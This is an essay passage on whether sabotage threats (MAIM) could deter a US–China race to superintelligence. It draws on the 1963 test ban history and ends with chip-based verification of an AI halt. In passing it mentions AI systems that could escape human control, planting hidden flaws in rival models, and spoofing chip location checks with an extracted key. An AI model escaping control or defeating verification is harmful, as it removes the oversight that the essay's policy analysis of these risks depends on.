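In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either country would know when to sabotage the other's AI projects. Governments can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's r1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. China would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that work on frontier models, some at several sites. A country close to success would also have good reason to spread false information suggesting it was behind.

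MIRI adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that they often make it more capable after training. A foreign government would know even less. A red line at fully automated AI research also leaves little margin for error, because a company could quickly switch the systems it uses for ordinary software work to fully automated AI research.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take at least months. They reply that if it proved faster, governments could use inspections to enforce earlier red lines. But that would help only after the rivals had agreed to inspections.

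The difficulty is probably greater for Washington than for Beijing. Arnold attributes this to lax security at Western laboratories and to the fewer limits China's authorities face when they hunt for foreign spies. But Delaney points out that predicting how an American project would affect the balance of power is harder than following its progress. Chinese leaders might have all the evidence they needed and still fail to act because they doubted that today's methods could lead to superintelligence.

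Americans might hesitate too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants were told that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They concentrated on how the United States could better understand frontier AI at home and abroad.

### How long sabotage would delay a project

Developers save copies of a model during training, so a saboteur who corrupts a training run may destroy only the work done since the last good copy. Attacks on hardware could do more damage, but MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI companies use different kinds of hardware in many locations, and operators who noticed an attack could stop it from spreading by cutting the power.

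David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, has watched American and Chinese players sabotage each other's AI projects in two tabletop exercises. Both sides usually continued, but more slowly. He did not see espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop development altogether, though he acknowledges that two exercises are a small sample.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in a 2025 commentary that even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. A country that voluntarily stops its programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if they don't prevent superintelligence. A builder that expects sabotage must spend money on protection instead of research. It may also choose less dangerous methods if its rivals reserve their most severe threats for fully automated research.

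The RAND argument is strongest when only one country has to stop. In a mutual halt, the builder gives up its programme but no longer has to fear its rival's. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with sabotage, each country got 10 from a mutual halt, 12 from racing alone without interference, and 5 from racing alone until a rival disabled its project. If the last payoff is *v*, the threat makes racing alone worse than a mutual halt when the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 2 / (12 − *v*), which is two in seven when *v* is 5. If sabotage only slowed the racer and left it with 9, the chance would have to exceed two in three. If the racer could still expect 10 or more after sabotage, even certain sabotage would not make a mutual halt more attractive.

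The value of a delay therefore depends on the lead the follower has to close. Six months of disruption could let a follower catch up, or nearly catch up, with a country three to eight months ahead. If the leader's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, the same six months might only postpone the follower's defeat. Delaney suggests that sabotage could have longer-lasting effects if China planted hidden flaws in American models, or claimed to have done so, and left American forces afraid to rely on them.

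### Whether a nuclear power would believe the threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable trigger and near-certain retaliation. They think MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reject much of this comparison because MAIM does not depend on retaliation.

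But the target can also threaten the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of future American domination to the risk of nuclear war now. If such threats deter cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, they may also deter attacks on American data centres.

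The RAND critics argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on smaller attacks, which could show that a country was willing to go further. They also expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

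Attitudes have already begun to change. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. In August Stokes urged Washington to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. According to the French technology site Developpez.com (*Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*), he discussed military strikes on Chinese data centres but called them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. A report on the Chinese news site Guancha, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), relayed criticism that the idea was extremely reckless and would push technological competition towards open war.

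These events make strikes on data centres easier to imagine, but a threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres would be much harder to believe, because the United States and China have nuclear weapons and the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain do not. Hacking and covert damage are more plausible, because states already use them against each other. But they are also the forms of sabotage least likely to stop a project, which is a problem for MAIM.

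### Who has most reason to attack

Burdette and Demelash's RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conditions that might lead a state to start a war over AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI quotes their finding that the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead.

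They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies largely on a follower's willingness to attack before the leader succeeds. The greater danger may be that a leader that already has AGI attacks a follower that is catching up. A follower that foresaw this would have another reason to want an early mutual halt, but the leader might decide to finish first and then protect its monopoly.

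### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

American officials faced a similar decision in the early 1960s, when they considered whether to stop China from getting nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy was particularly worried, and his administration studied options ranging from diplomatic pressure to sabotage and air strikes. In July 1963 he asked Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, although his relations with China were breaking down.

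By 1964 some American officials had become less alarmed. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. Bombing might also miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and China could rebuild the rest. In September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike but remained open to joint action with Moscow. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave them no encouragement. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

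The test also exposed the limits of American intelligence. In late August, analysts had judged that the test would probably not happen before the end of the year. They had also expected China to use plutonium, but debris from the explosion showed that the bomb contained enriched uranium. AI would be harder to monitor, because an advance in algorithms need not leave a physical trace.

The Soviet Union considered attacking China five years later, after fighting broke out on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China had thermonuclear weapons by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

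Governments have been more willing to use force against weaker states. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010, and American aircraft bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. None of the targeted states had nuclear weapons. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, but Iraq began a larger secret programme after losing Osirak.

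Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the Iranian case, which shows that a powerful state will sometimes attack a programme it fears. But Iran, unlike China, could not threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation. The American decision in 1964 is more discouraging for MAIM, because the United States chose not to attack China's nuclear programme even though China did not yet have nuclear weapons.

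The comparison with 1964 has limits too. American officials held back partly because they thought the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb, but leaders who expected superintelligence to end their country's independence might take greater risks. An attack today could also be more dangerous. In 1963 and 1964, Washington hoped that Soviet cooperation would reduce the risk of a wider war, but a confrontation between the United States and China would have no third superpower to help reduce that risk.

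### Acting on a false alarm

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that MAIM could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each country would watch the other's AI so anxiously that it might mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials believe it is racing to superintelligence. Each side might also attack early because it expected the other to.

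Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival's project has a 5% chance of being near the danger point in any given year. Suppose spies would detect a real danger 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless years. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third would be correct.

A frightened government might attack anyway. If it considered being dominated five times as bad as the conflict an attack would cause, and expected the attack to succeed, it would do better to attack whenever it saw more than a 20% chance of being dominated. In this example, an alarm that was probably false would still be enough to justify an attack.

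Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race itself, and think clearer red lines and an escalation ladder would reduce it. Starting with small attacks would make mistakes less harmful, but it would also make governments more willing to act on weak evidence. If the first step were only a fiftieth as bad as domination, the same calculation would favour it at any risk above 2%. Such a standoff could involve frequent minor sabotage, some of it against harmless projects.

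Clearer red lines would not entirely solve the problem, because a builder could approach them in steps too small to justify an attack. Delaney answers that vague lines can still deter to some degree. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

Slowing development could also give governments more time to misjudge each other. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI could be more dangerous than its arrival, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But Miles Brundage expects a faster race to cause accidents as developers take less care. Sabotage would slow development but encourage secrecy, so it could prolong the uncertainty that worries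 Kreps. Inspections would address both concerns better, because they could make a slower pace easier to observe.

### Hidden and hardened projects

A government that expects sabotage has reason to protect its AI. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could defy the threat by fortifying its data centres, concealing its progress and committing in advance to massive retaliation. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

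Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening data centres while refusing to negotiate as a sign of hostile intentions. But Iran's attacks in the Gulf gave governments another reason to protect data centres, even if they have no plans for superintelligence. Defense.info describes an American effort to harden and expand computing capacity, and warns of an even greater concentration of vulnerable facilities near the Pentagon. China could struggle to tell ordinary defence from preparations for a bid for dominance.

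More recent RAND proposals recommend much of what MAIM discourages. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its facilities in case the promise fails. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want American AI to be able to withstand disruption. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

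These proposals could make war less likely, but they would also remove the pressure that is supposed to produce a halt. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, without giving any country a sudden chance to dominate. His approach would be less reassuring if AI began to improve itself quickly. It would also leave each country unable to stop the other from building a system that could escape control and endanger both.

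### A halt, a slower race or a hidden one

If threats of sabotage did work, they would most likely slow the race. The attacks a nuclear-armed rival would find most credible would mainly cause delays, and Abecassis's tabletop exercises followed this pattern. Hendrycks and Khoja would also consider MAIM useful if it persuaded a country to avoid fully automated research while continuing with safer methods. That could reduce the risk of losing control and give safety researchers more time, but AI would still become more capable.

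A threat could also drive the most dangerous work into hiding. Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers might use concealed data centres or divide training among many locations. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether a project was dangerous, and a government might distrust even a rival that had really stopped. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent the attack. Near the end of a race, the threat might therefore lead such a country to speed up.

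A threat of sabotage would produce a halt only if the country making it stopped too. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American AI while racing ahead with its own. He is more hopeful that Washington would accept a joint slowdown, and thinks China might be willing to offer one if it were worried enough to attack. Each government would then need a way to detect whether the other was secretly racing ahead, because it could not enforce the agreement by sabotaging a project it had not found.

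Whether such a slowdown would be worth the risk of war depends on how much safer it would make AI. Suppose an American official values a future dominated by the United States at 1, a future shared with China at 0.7, and either nuclear war or loss of control of AI at 0. If an unrestricted American race has a 50% chance of ending with AI under control, racing is worth 0.5. If a joint slowdown raises that chance to 80%, the slowdown is worth 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7). The official should then prefer the threat of sabotage to the race only if the threat brings a slowdown and has less than about an 11% chance of causing nuclear war. If the slowdown raised the chance of keeping control only to 70%, it would be worth 0.49, and the official would prefer to race even with no risk of war.

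## What does the 1963 test ban show?

In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Two hostile great powers gave up something dangerous together, without either having to sabotage the other first. The treaty seems to support the hope that a bad enough scare could bring about a mutual halt to frontier AI, although the two countries had already stopped all their tests in 1958, without a treaty, and that halt collapsed in 1961.

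### Fallout and the first talks

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was much more ambitious. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American delegate to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control every dangerous nuclear activity, with free access for inspectors and penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the United States to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. The Baruch Plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

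Nuclear tests became a public issue in the 1950s. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with a force of 15 megatons (equal to 15 million tons of TNT), nearly twice what its designers expected. Its fallout made about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr and Montford 2003). The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one crew member. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, denied that fallout was harming anyone, although its own studies had raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

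President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop nuclear testing, partly to improve his country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in 1954. The Soviet Union increased the pressure in March 1958 by announcing that it would stop first. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban began on 31 October.

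### A halt without a treaty

The informal moratorium that followed covered every kind of test, so it resembles a mutual halt to frontier AI more closely than the later treaty does. The three countries relied on matching promises without inspections, yet they went nearly three years without a full-scale test, as Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

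The negotiators almost turned the moratorium into a treaty. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed to ban all but the smaller underground tests, and to suspend those while scientists from both sides studied how to detect them. Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

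Suspicion grew as the talks dragged on. In April 1961 the CIA director told President Kennedy that detecting a small secret Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". A month later, American scientists and defence officials argued that the United States had to prepare for more tests because it did not know what others would do.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. A Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, later explained that his country could not allow the United States to keep its advantage in weapons development, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an overview of the official American record. The United States did have an advantage, and in 1958 a panel led by physicist Hans Bethe had told Eisenhower that a test ban would leave it ahead in nearly every class of weapon.

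Kennedy ordered underground tests after the third Soviet explosion, although a scientific panel had recently seen no urgent need for them. "What choice did we have?" he said afterwards. "They had spit in our eye three times." In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, a record.

The Soviet Union, the follower, broke the halt, as the model by Roussel and colleagues would suggest for a follower with little to gain from pausing. In the version of their model where only the follower races, the leader keeps pausing, but Kennedy resumed testing within two weeks, mainly because he did not want to look weak. The Soviet Union announced its tests shortly before they began, so better detection could not have saved the moratorium. An AI halt that froze an American lead could end the same way, with China openly deciding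 to resume.

### From the Cuban crisis to the treaty

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union two draft treaties. One would have banned all tests and required inspections. The other would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, and needed no inspections. The Soviet Union immediately rejected both.

In October, American spy planes found that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for several days both governments feared they were about to go to war, until Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In their last messages of the crisis, both men mentioned arms control. Kennedy wrote, "Perhaps now, as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress". Yet the United States continued its series of atmospheric tests in the Pacific until 3 November.

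The next attempt at an agreement made relations worse. In December Khrushchev said he would accept two or three inspections a year, having refused them altogether since late 1961. He believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately offered two to four, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Kennedy (1963) welcomed the offer in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* and agreed that nuclear weapons made it necessary to eliminate war, but he would not accept so few inspections. Talks in New York in January failed. James Goodby, who worked on the test ban at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that Khrushchev was deeply offended.

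Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, revived the talks. In March 1963 he urged Kennedy to try again, and they wrote to Khrushchev together on 15 April. In the letter, preserved in a *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), they reminded him that both had told him in October they meant to make new efforts on disarmament. When the American and British ambassadors delivered it, Khrushchev spent most of the meeting complaining about the New York talks. But on 8 May he agreed to receive special envoys in Moscow.

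Kennedy announced the mission on 10 June in a speech at American University. He called for a less hostile view of the Soviet Union and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link for urgent messages between their leaders. It is an obvious model for an AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

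On 2 July Khrushchev said for the first time that he would accept a partial ban without a moratorium on underground tests. The Moscow talks opened on 15 July and lasted ten days. The negotiators worked from the draft that the Soviet Union had rejected the previous August and changed two main points. The United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union accepted one allowing countries to withdraw. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and in September the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

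### How much the crisis explains

The crisis affected both leaders. During it, Khrushchev warned Kennedy that "the more the two of us pull, the tighter that knot will be tied". In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that there might have been a nuclear war if the Soviet leaders had had only an hour or two to respond. Goodby notes that historians generally consider the crisis the main reason Khrushchev became interested in a test ban again.

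Khrushchev offered a few inspections in December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, but withdrew the offer in July 1963. The treaty became possible when he instead accepted a partial ban, which the United States or Britain had proposed in different forms in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962. The crisis may have helped to change his mind, but he did not say so for more than eight months.

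A frightening crisis can push rivals towards an agreement, but confrontations before the Cuban missile crisis had the opposite effect. The U-2 incident destroyed an agreement that was almost complete, and the Berlin crisis helped to end the moratorium. Berlin may even have been more dangerous than Cuba. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, quote Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official at the time, who thought the risk of nuclear confrontation was greater in 1961 than over Cuba.

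By 1963, relations between Moscow and Beijing were also breaking down, and Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. Khrushchev met a Chinese delegation that July and opened the test ban talks while the quarrel was at its height. According to Wang (2020), scholars have generally argued that Kennedy used the treaty to deepen the split, but Wang thinks he was more interested in taking advantage of it.

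Both governments also wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them by the 1970s. He worried most about China, and his officials considered military action against its bomb programme. Khrushchev worried about West Germany. Wenger and Suri argue that the treaty grew out of this shared interest as well as the crisis. Each superpower was losing control of its allies, and a ban on atmospheric tests would make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

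Concern about fallout mattered too, especially to Kennedy. When he approved the tests of April 1962, an official recorded that everyone but the president seemed to think radiation in milk was not a real problem. Campaigners in the United States and Europe had demanded an end to atmospheric testing for years, and some influential Soviet scientists also wanted a ban.

Further atmospheric tests had also become less valuable. Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's advisers, reported that the 1962 series had produced information of "moderate importance" but was unlikely to affect the strategic balance. Both countries had just completed large programmes of tests, so they lost less by giving up the next one than they would have in 1961.

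Goodby gives much of the credit to his own agency, which drafted the partial ban in the summer of 1962, before the crisis. He thinks the treaty would probably have had to wait for a second Kennedy term without the agency's work. He may overrate his colleagues, but the existing draft does explain how the negotiators finished in ten days. The crisis made both leaders more willing to sign a treaty, and they already had a short, simple one to work from. People who expect an AI accident to lead to a halt would have to prepare the terms beforehand, or leaders could lose their willingness to act while officials argued over definitions.

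### Why the treaty allowed underground tests

A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide because it produces sound waves, light, radio signals and radioactive debris that instruments can detect from other countries. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost immediately.

An underground explosion produces shock waves that can look like those of a small earthquake. In early 1959 the American government announced that new data showed the two were even harder to tell apart than the Geneva experts had believed. The announcement outraged Soviet negotiators, who suspected a pretext for breaking off the talks. The data were wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that several years passed before anyone corrected the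 mistake.

Critics of a ban also imagined ways to cheat. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavern. A ten-kiloton test would need a cavern of about a million cubic metres, costing $2 million to $4 million. Robert Bacher, a scientist at the California Institute of Technology who reported to senior officials on the problem, doubted anyone would attempt it, but he could not fault the theory. Eisenhower concluded in July 1959 that controlling underground tests "appeared impossible".

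The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The two sides argued for three years about how many visits to allow.

| Date | Inspections a year the West wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 | 2 or 3 |
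| July 1963 | No number proposed | None |

*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report on Papers Past, says that in April 1963 the Western governments had offered about 30 inspections over seven years. Kennedy had already authorised his negotiators to settle for five a year, so the two sides were two or three inspections a year apart. Burr and Montford doubt that closing this gap would have been enough for an agreement, because the sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work.

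The original demand for 20 inspections came from a plan to check a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If a country carried out five secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 visits would give them a 67% chance of reaching at least one of the five. Eight visits would give a 34% chance, and three only 14%. Better information about earthquakes could make up for fewer visits. If there were only 40 unidentified tremors, eight visits would give the same 67% chance as 20 visits among 100. An American research programme called Vela found fewer small tremors in the Soviet Union than the Air Force had estimated, which helped Washington to lower its demands.

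Several American officials accepted that some cheating might go undetected. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to settle for an "imperfect" system that still gave a violator good reason to fear being caught. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the United States would be in more danger without a test ban than with one. But Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and he did not believe senators would accept three inspections after American negotiators had spent years asking for 20.

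A country that is behind can have a good reason to refuse inspections even if it intends to keep an agreement. Khrushchev regarded inspection as spying and compared Western assurances to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

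Leaving out underground tests removed the problem, but detection was still imperfect. In June 1963, American sensors picked up signals that might have come from a Soviet atmospheric test. The State Department wanted to raise the matter publicly, but Macmillan advised Kennedy to say nothing, and the talks went ahead. If Kennedy had been less committed to a treaty, these signals could have ended the talks.

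### What the treaty changed

The treaty largely achieved what its public supporters wanted most. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again, and fallout declined. More than 120 countries eventually joined. France and China refused because they saw the treaty as hypocrisy by countries that had already perfected their weapons. France carried out about 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific by 1974, and China carried out 23 between 1964 and 1980.

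The treaty did not slow the superpowers' arms race. From 1963 until testing stopped in the early 1990s, the United States carried out more than 700 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500, almost all of them underground. The American arsenal peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

Kennedy had agreed to much of this testing to get the treaty approved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the American armed forces, had opposed a ban. Kimball and Boese explain that Kennedy won their support by promising an ambitious programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Until 1993, the United States also kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric testing, at a total cost of at least $1.6 billion. This readiness reassured the Senate somewhat, but it also meant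 the United States could have left the treaty quickly.

The partial ban may have delayed a complete one. Kimball and Boese argue that the public put less pressure on governments to go further once the mushroom clouds and fallout were gone. In 1991 other countries tried to amend the 1963 treaty to cover underground tests, but the United States said it would block any such change, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Negotiators completed a comprehensive test ban only in 1996, and it has never come into force.

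After the test ban, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Talks on both subjects had begun under Kennedy. The test ban was not the only cause of these treaties, but it gave the United States and the Soviet Union experience in reaching and keeping an agreement.

An early, complete ban would have done more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* argues that such a ban could have prevented the hydrogen bomb and the small warheads that later let one missile carry several. By 1963 both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs. People who want to stop AI before superintelligence can make a similar argument for acting early, though it was harder to persuade governments to give up weapons whose importance they could only guess at.

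### How far AI resembles nuclear testing

Writers on AI disagree about how useful this history is. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2024), Eoin McNamara thinks arms control offers some lessons for AI but warns against treating the two technologies as equivalent. *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, a 2024 article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, is more sceptical. It calls the idea that either country would voluntarily hold back its AI before progress reached an obvious plateau "absurd", though it sees some value in talking.

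People could picture the danger of nuclear weapons. They had seen photographs of Hiroshima and read about radioactive milk, and no serious official doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. Experts still disagree about whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity, as Eoin McNamara points out. An AI accident might change that, but it would have to make the American and Chinese governments fear the technology itself, and not only each other. During the Berlin crisis, the American and Soviet governments' fear of each other led to more nuclear tests.

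Even a scare that pushes rivals to agree might produce an agreement that does little about the danger behind it. The Cuban crisis showed how a confrontation could lead to nuclear war, but the test ban did little to reduce that danger, which the hotline addressed more directly. In the test ban, Kennedy and Khrushchev chose a measure that was ready, popular and easy to check. After an AI accident, the United States and China might likewise agree to exchange warnings or ban a few alarming uses while their companies kept building more powerful systems.

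A forbidden AI project is also harder to distinguish from civilian work than an atmospheric nuclear test is. Such a test has a distinctive signature and hardly any civilian purpose, and negotiators dropped the clause on peaceful explosions that might have given a cheat an excuse. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification has worked in the past when the banned activity was separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian work, and that a project to build superintelligence would be both. This is plausible for the huge national project they have in mind, but less so for a company that uses the same chips to serve customers and to train its next model. That company's training looks more like an underground test, which an observer can detect without being sure what it is.

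The 1963 treaty differs most from a halt to frontier AI in what each side would give up. The treaty let both superpowers keep all their weapons and develop new ones through underground tests. A halt would be closer to the comprehensive test ban that Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to agree on. An AI agreement modeled on the 1963 treaty would forbid one especially dangerous method, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human researchers, and allow the rest. The United States and China might accept that more readily, but they could then reach dangerous capabilities by the permitted methods, just as the superpowers kept developing new warheads.

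By the end of 1962, American officials expected little from more atmospheric tests, and they could continue testing underground. This fits ChinaTalk's point about a plateau. Frontier AI has not reached a similar plateau, since each new generation of models is clearly better than the last. ChinaTalk notes that a new military capability typically took about a decade to reach the battlefield during the Cold War, whereas new AI capabilities appear every few months. But the moratorium of 1958 is a partial counterexample, because both superpowers stopped testing for almost three years even though their weapons were still improving quickly.

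The small number of leading countries makes an AI agreement easier. In 1963 three governments could end most of the world's atmospheric testing, and today the United States and China could stop most frontier AI development. Washington and Moscow could tolerate French and Chinese tests because a small nuclear arsenal did not threaten their own arsenals. The treaty also allowed them to withdraw, which American officials wanted partly in case China tested extensively. A third country that reached superintelligence during a halt could do far more harm, so the United States and China would need a similar right to withdraw or a joint plan to stop latecomers.

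Macmillan's role has no clear equivalent today. He led a nuclear power, took part in the negotiations and had Kennedy's trust, so he could keep pressing when American officials had given up. Eoin McNamara suggests that the European Union could start a series of small steps that others might match, an approach called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. Kennedy's promise to stop atmospheric tests while others did the same was such a step, and it helped because he controlled one of the two largest testing programmes. The European Union is well behind the United States and China in AI, so its restraint would reassure them much less.

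Private companies are another complication. In 1963 governments owned the weapons and decided when to test them. The American weapons laboratories still had influence, and Edward Teller, a former director of the one at Livermore, campaigned hard against a ban. But the government funded the laboratories, and Kennedy could offer them more money for underground work. AI companies answer to investors and customers, and they compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. Even if a government let them keep selling and refining their existing models during a halt, a company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres for the next generation would lose much more than the weapons laboratories did.

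## Could each side detect cheating in time?

Negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty got around their dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. A halt to frontier AI could not exempt activity that is hard to observe, because a secret training run might produce the kind of system the halt was meant to prevent. Even if both governments wanted to stop, each would need to know that the other had stopped and to detect any cheating early enough to respond.

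Suppose China secretly resumed development during a halt and needed nine months to overtake the United States. If American inspectors found out in month four and American companies took two months to restart, the United States would still be ahead. If they found out in month eight, the restart would come too late. Detection and restarting must together fit within the nine-month response window. The economist Gan points out that nuclear arms control had the same problem. An American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, treated gathering evidence, judging its importance and having countermeasures ready as separate tasks.

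### What inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They assume that a cheating government would be willing to spend billions of dollars on deception. Ideally, verification would make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

Most verification proposals start with chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites and satellites can rarely tell an AI data centre from any other kind. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones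 from the factory to the data centre. The millions of chips already in use are harder to find because nobody has kept a central record of them.

At each data centre, inspectors would count the chips, check their identity numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody removed chips. Future chips might report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. But a government that extracted a chip's secret key could make a different chip answer in its place.

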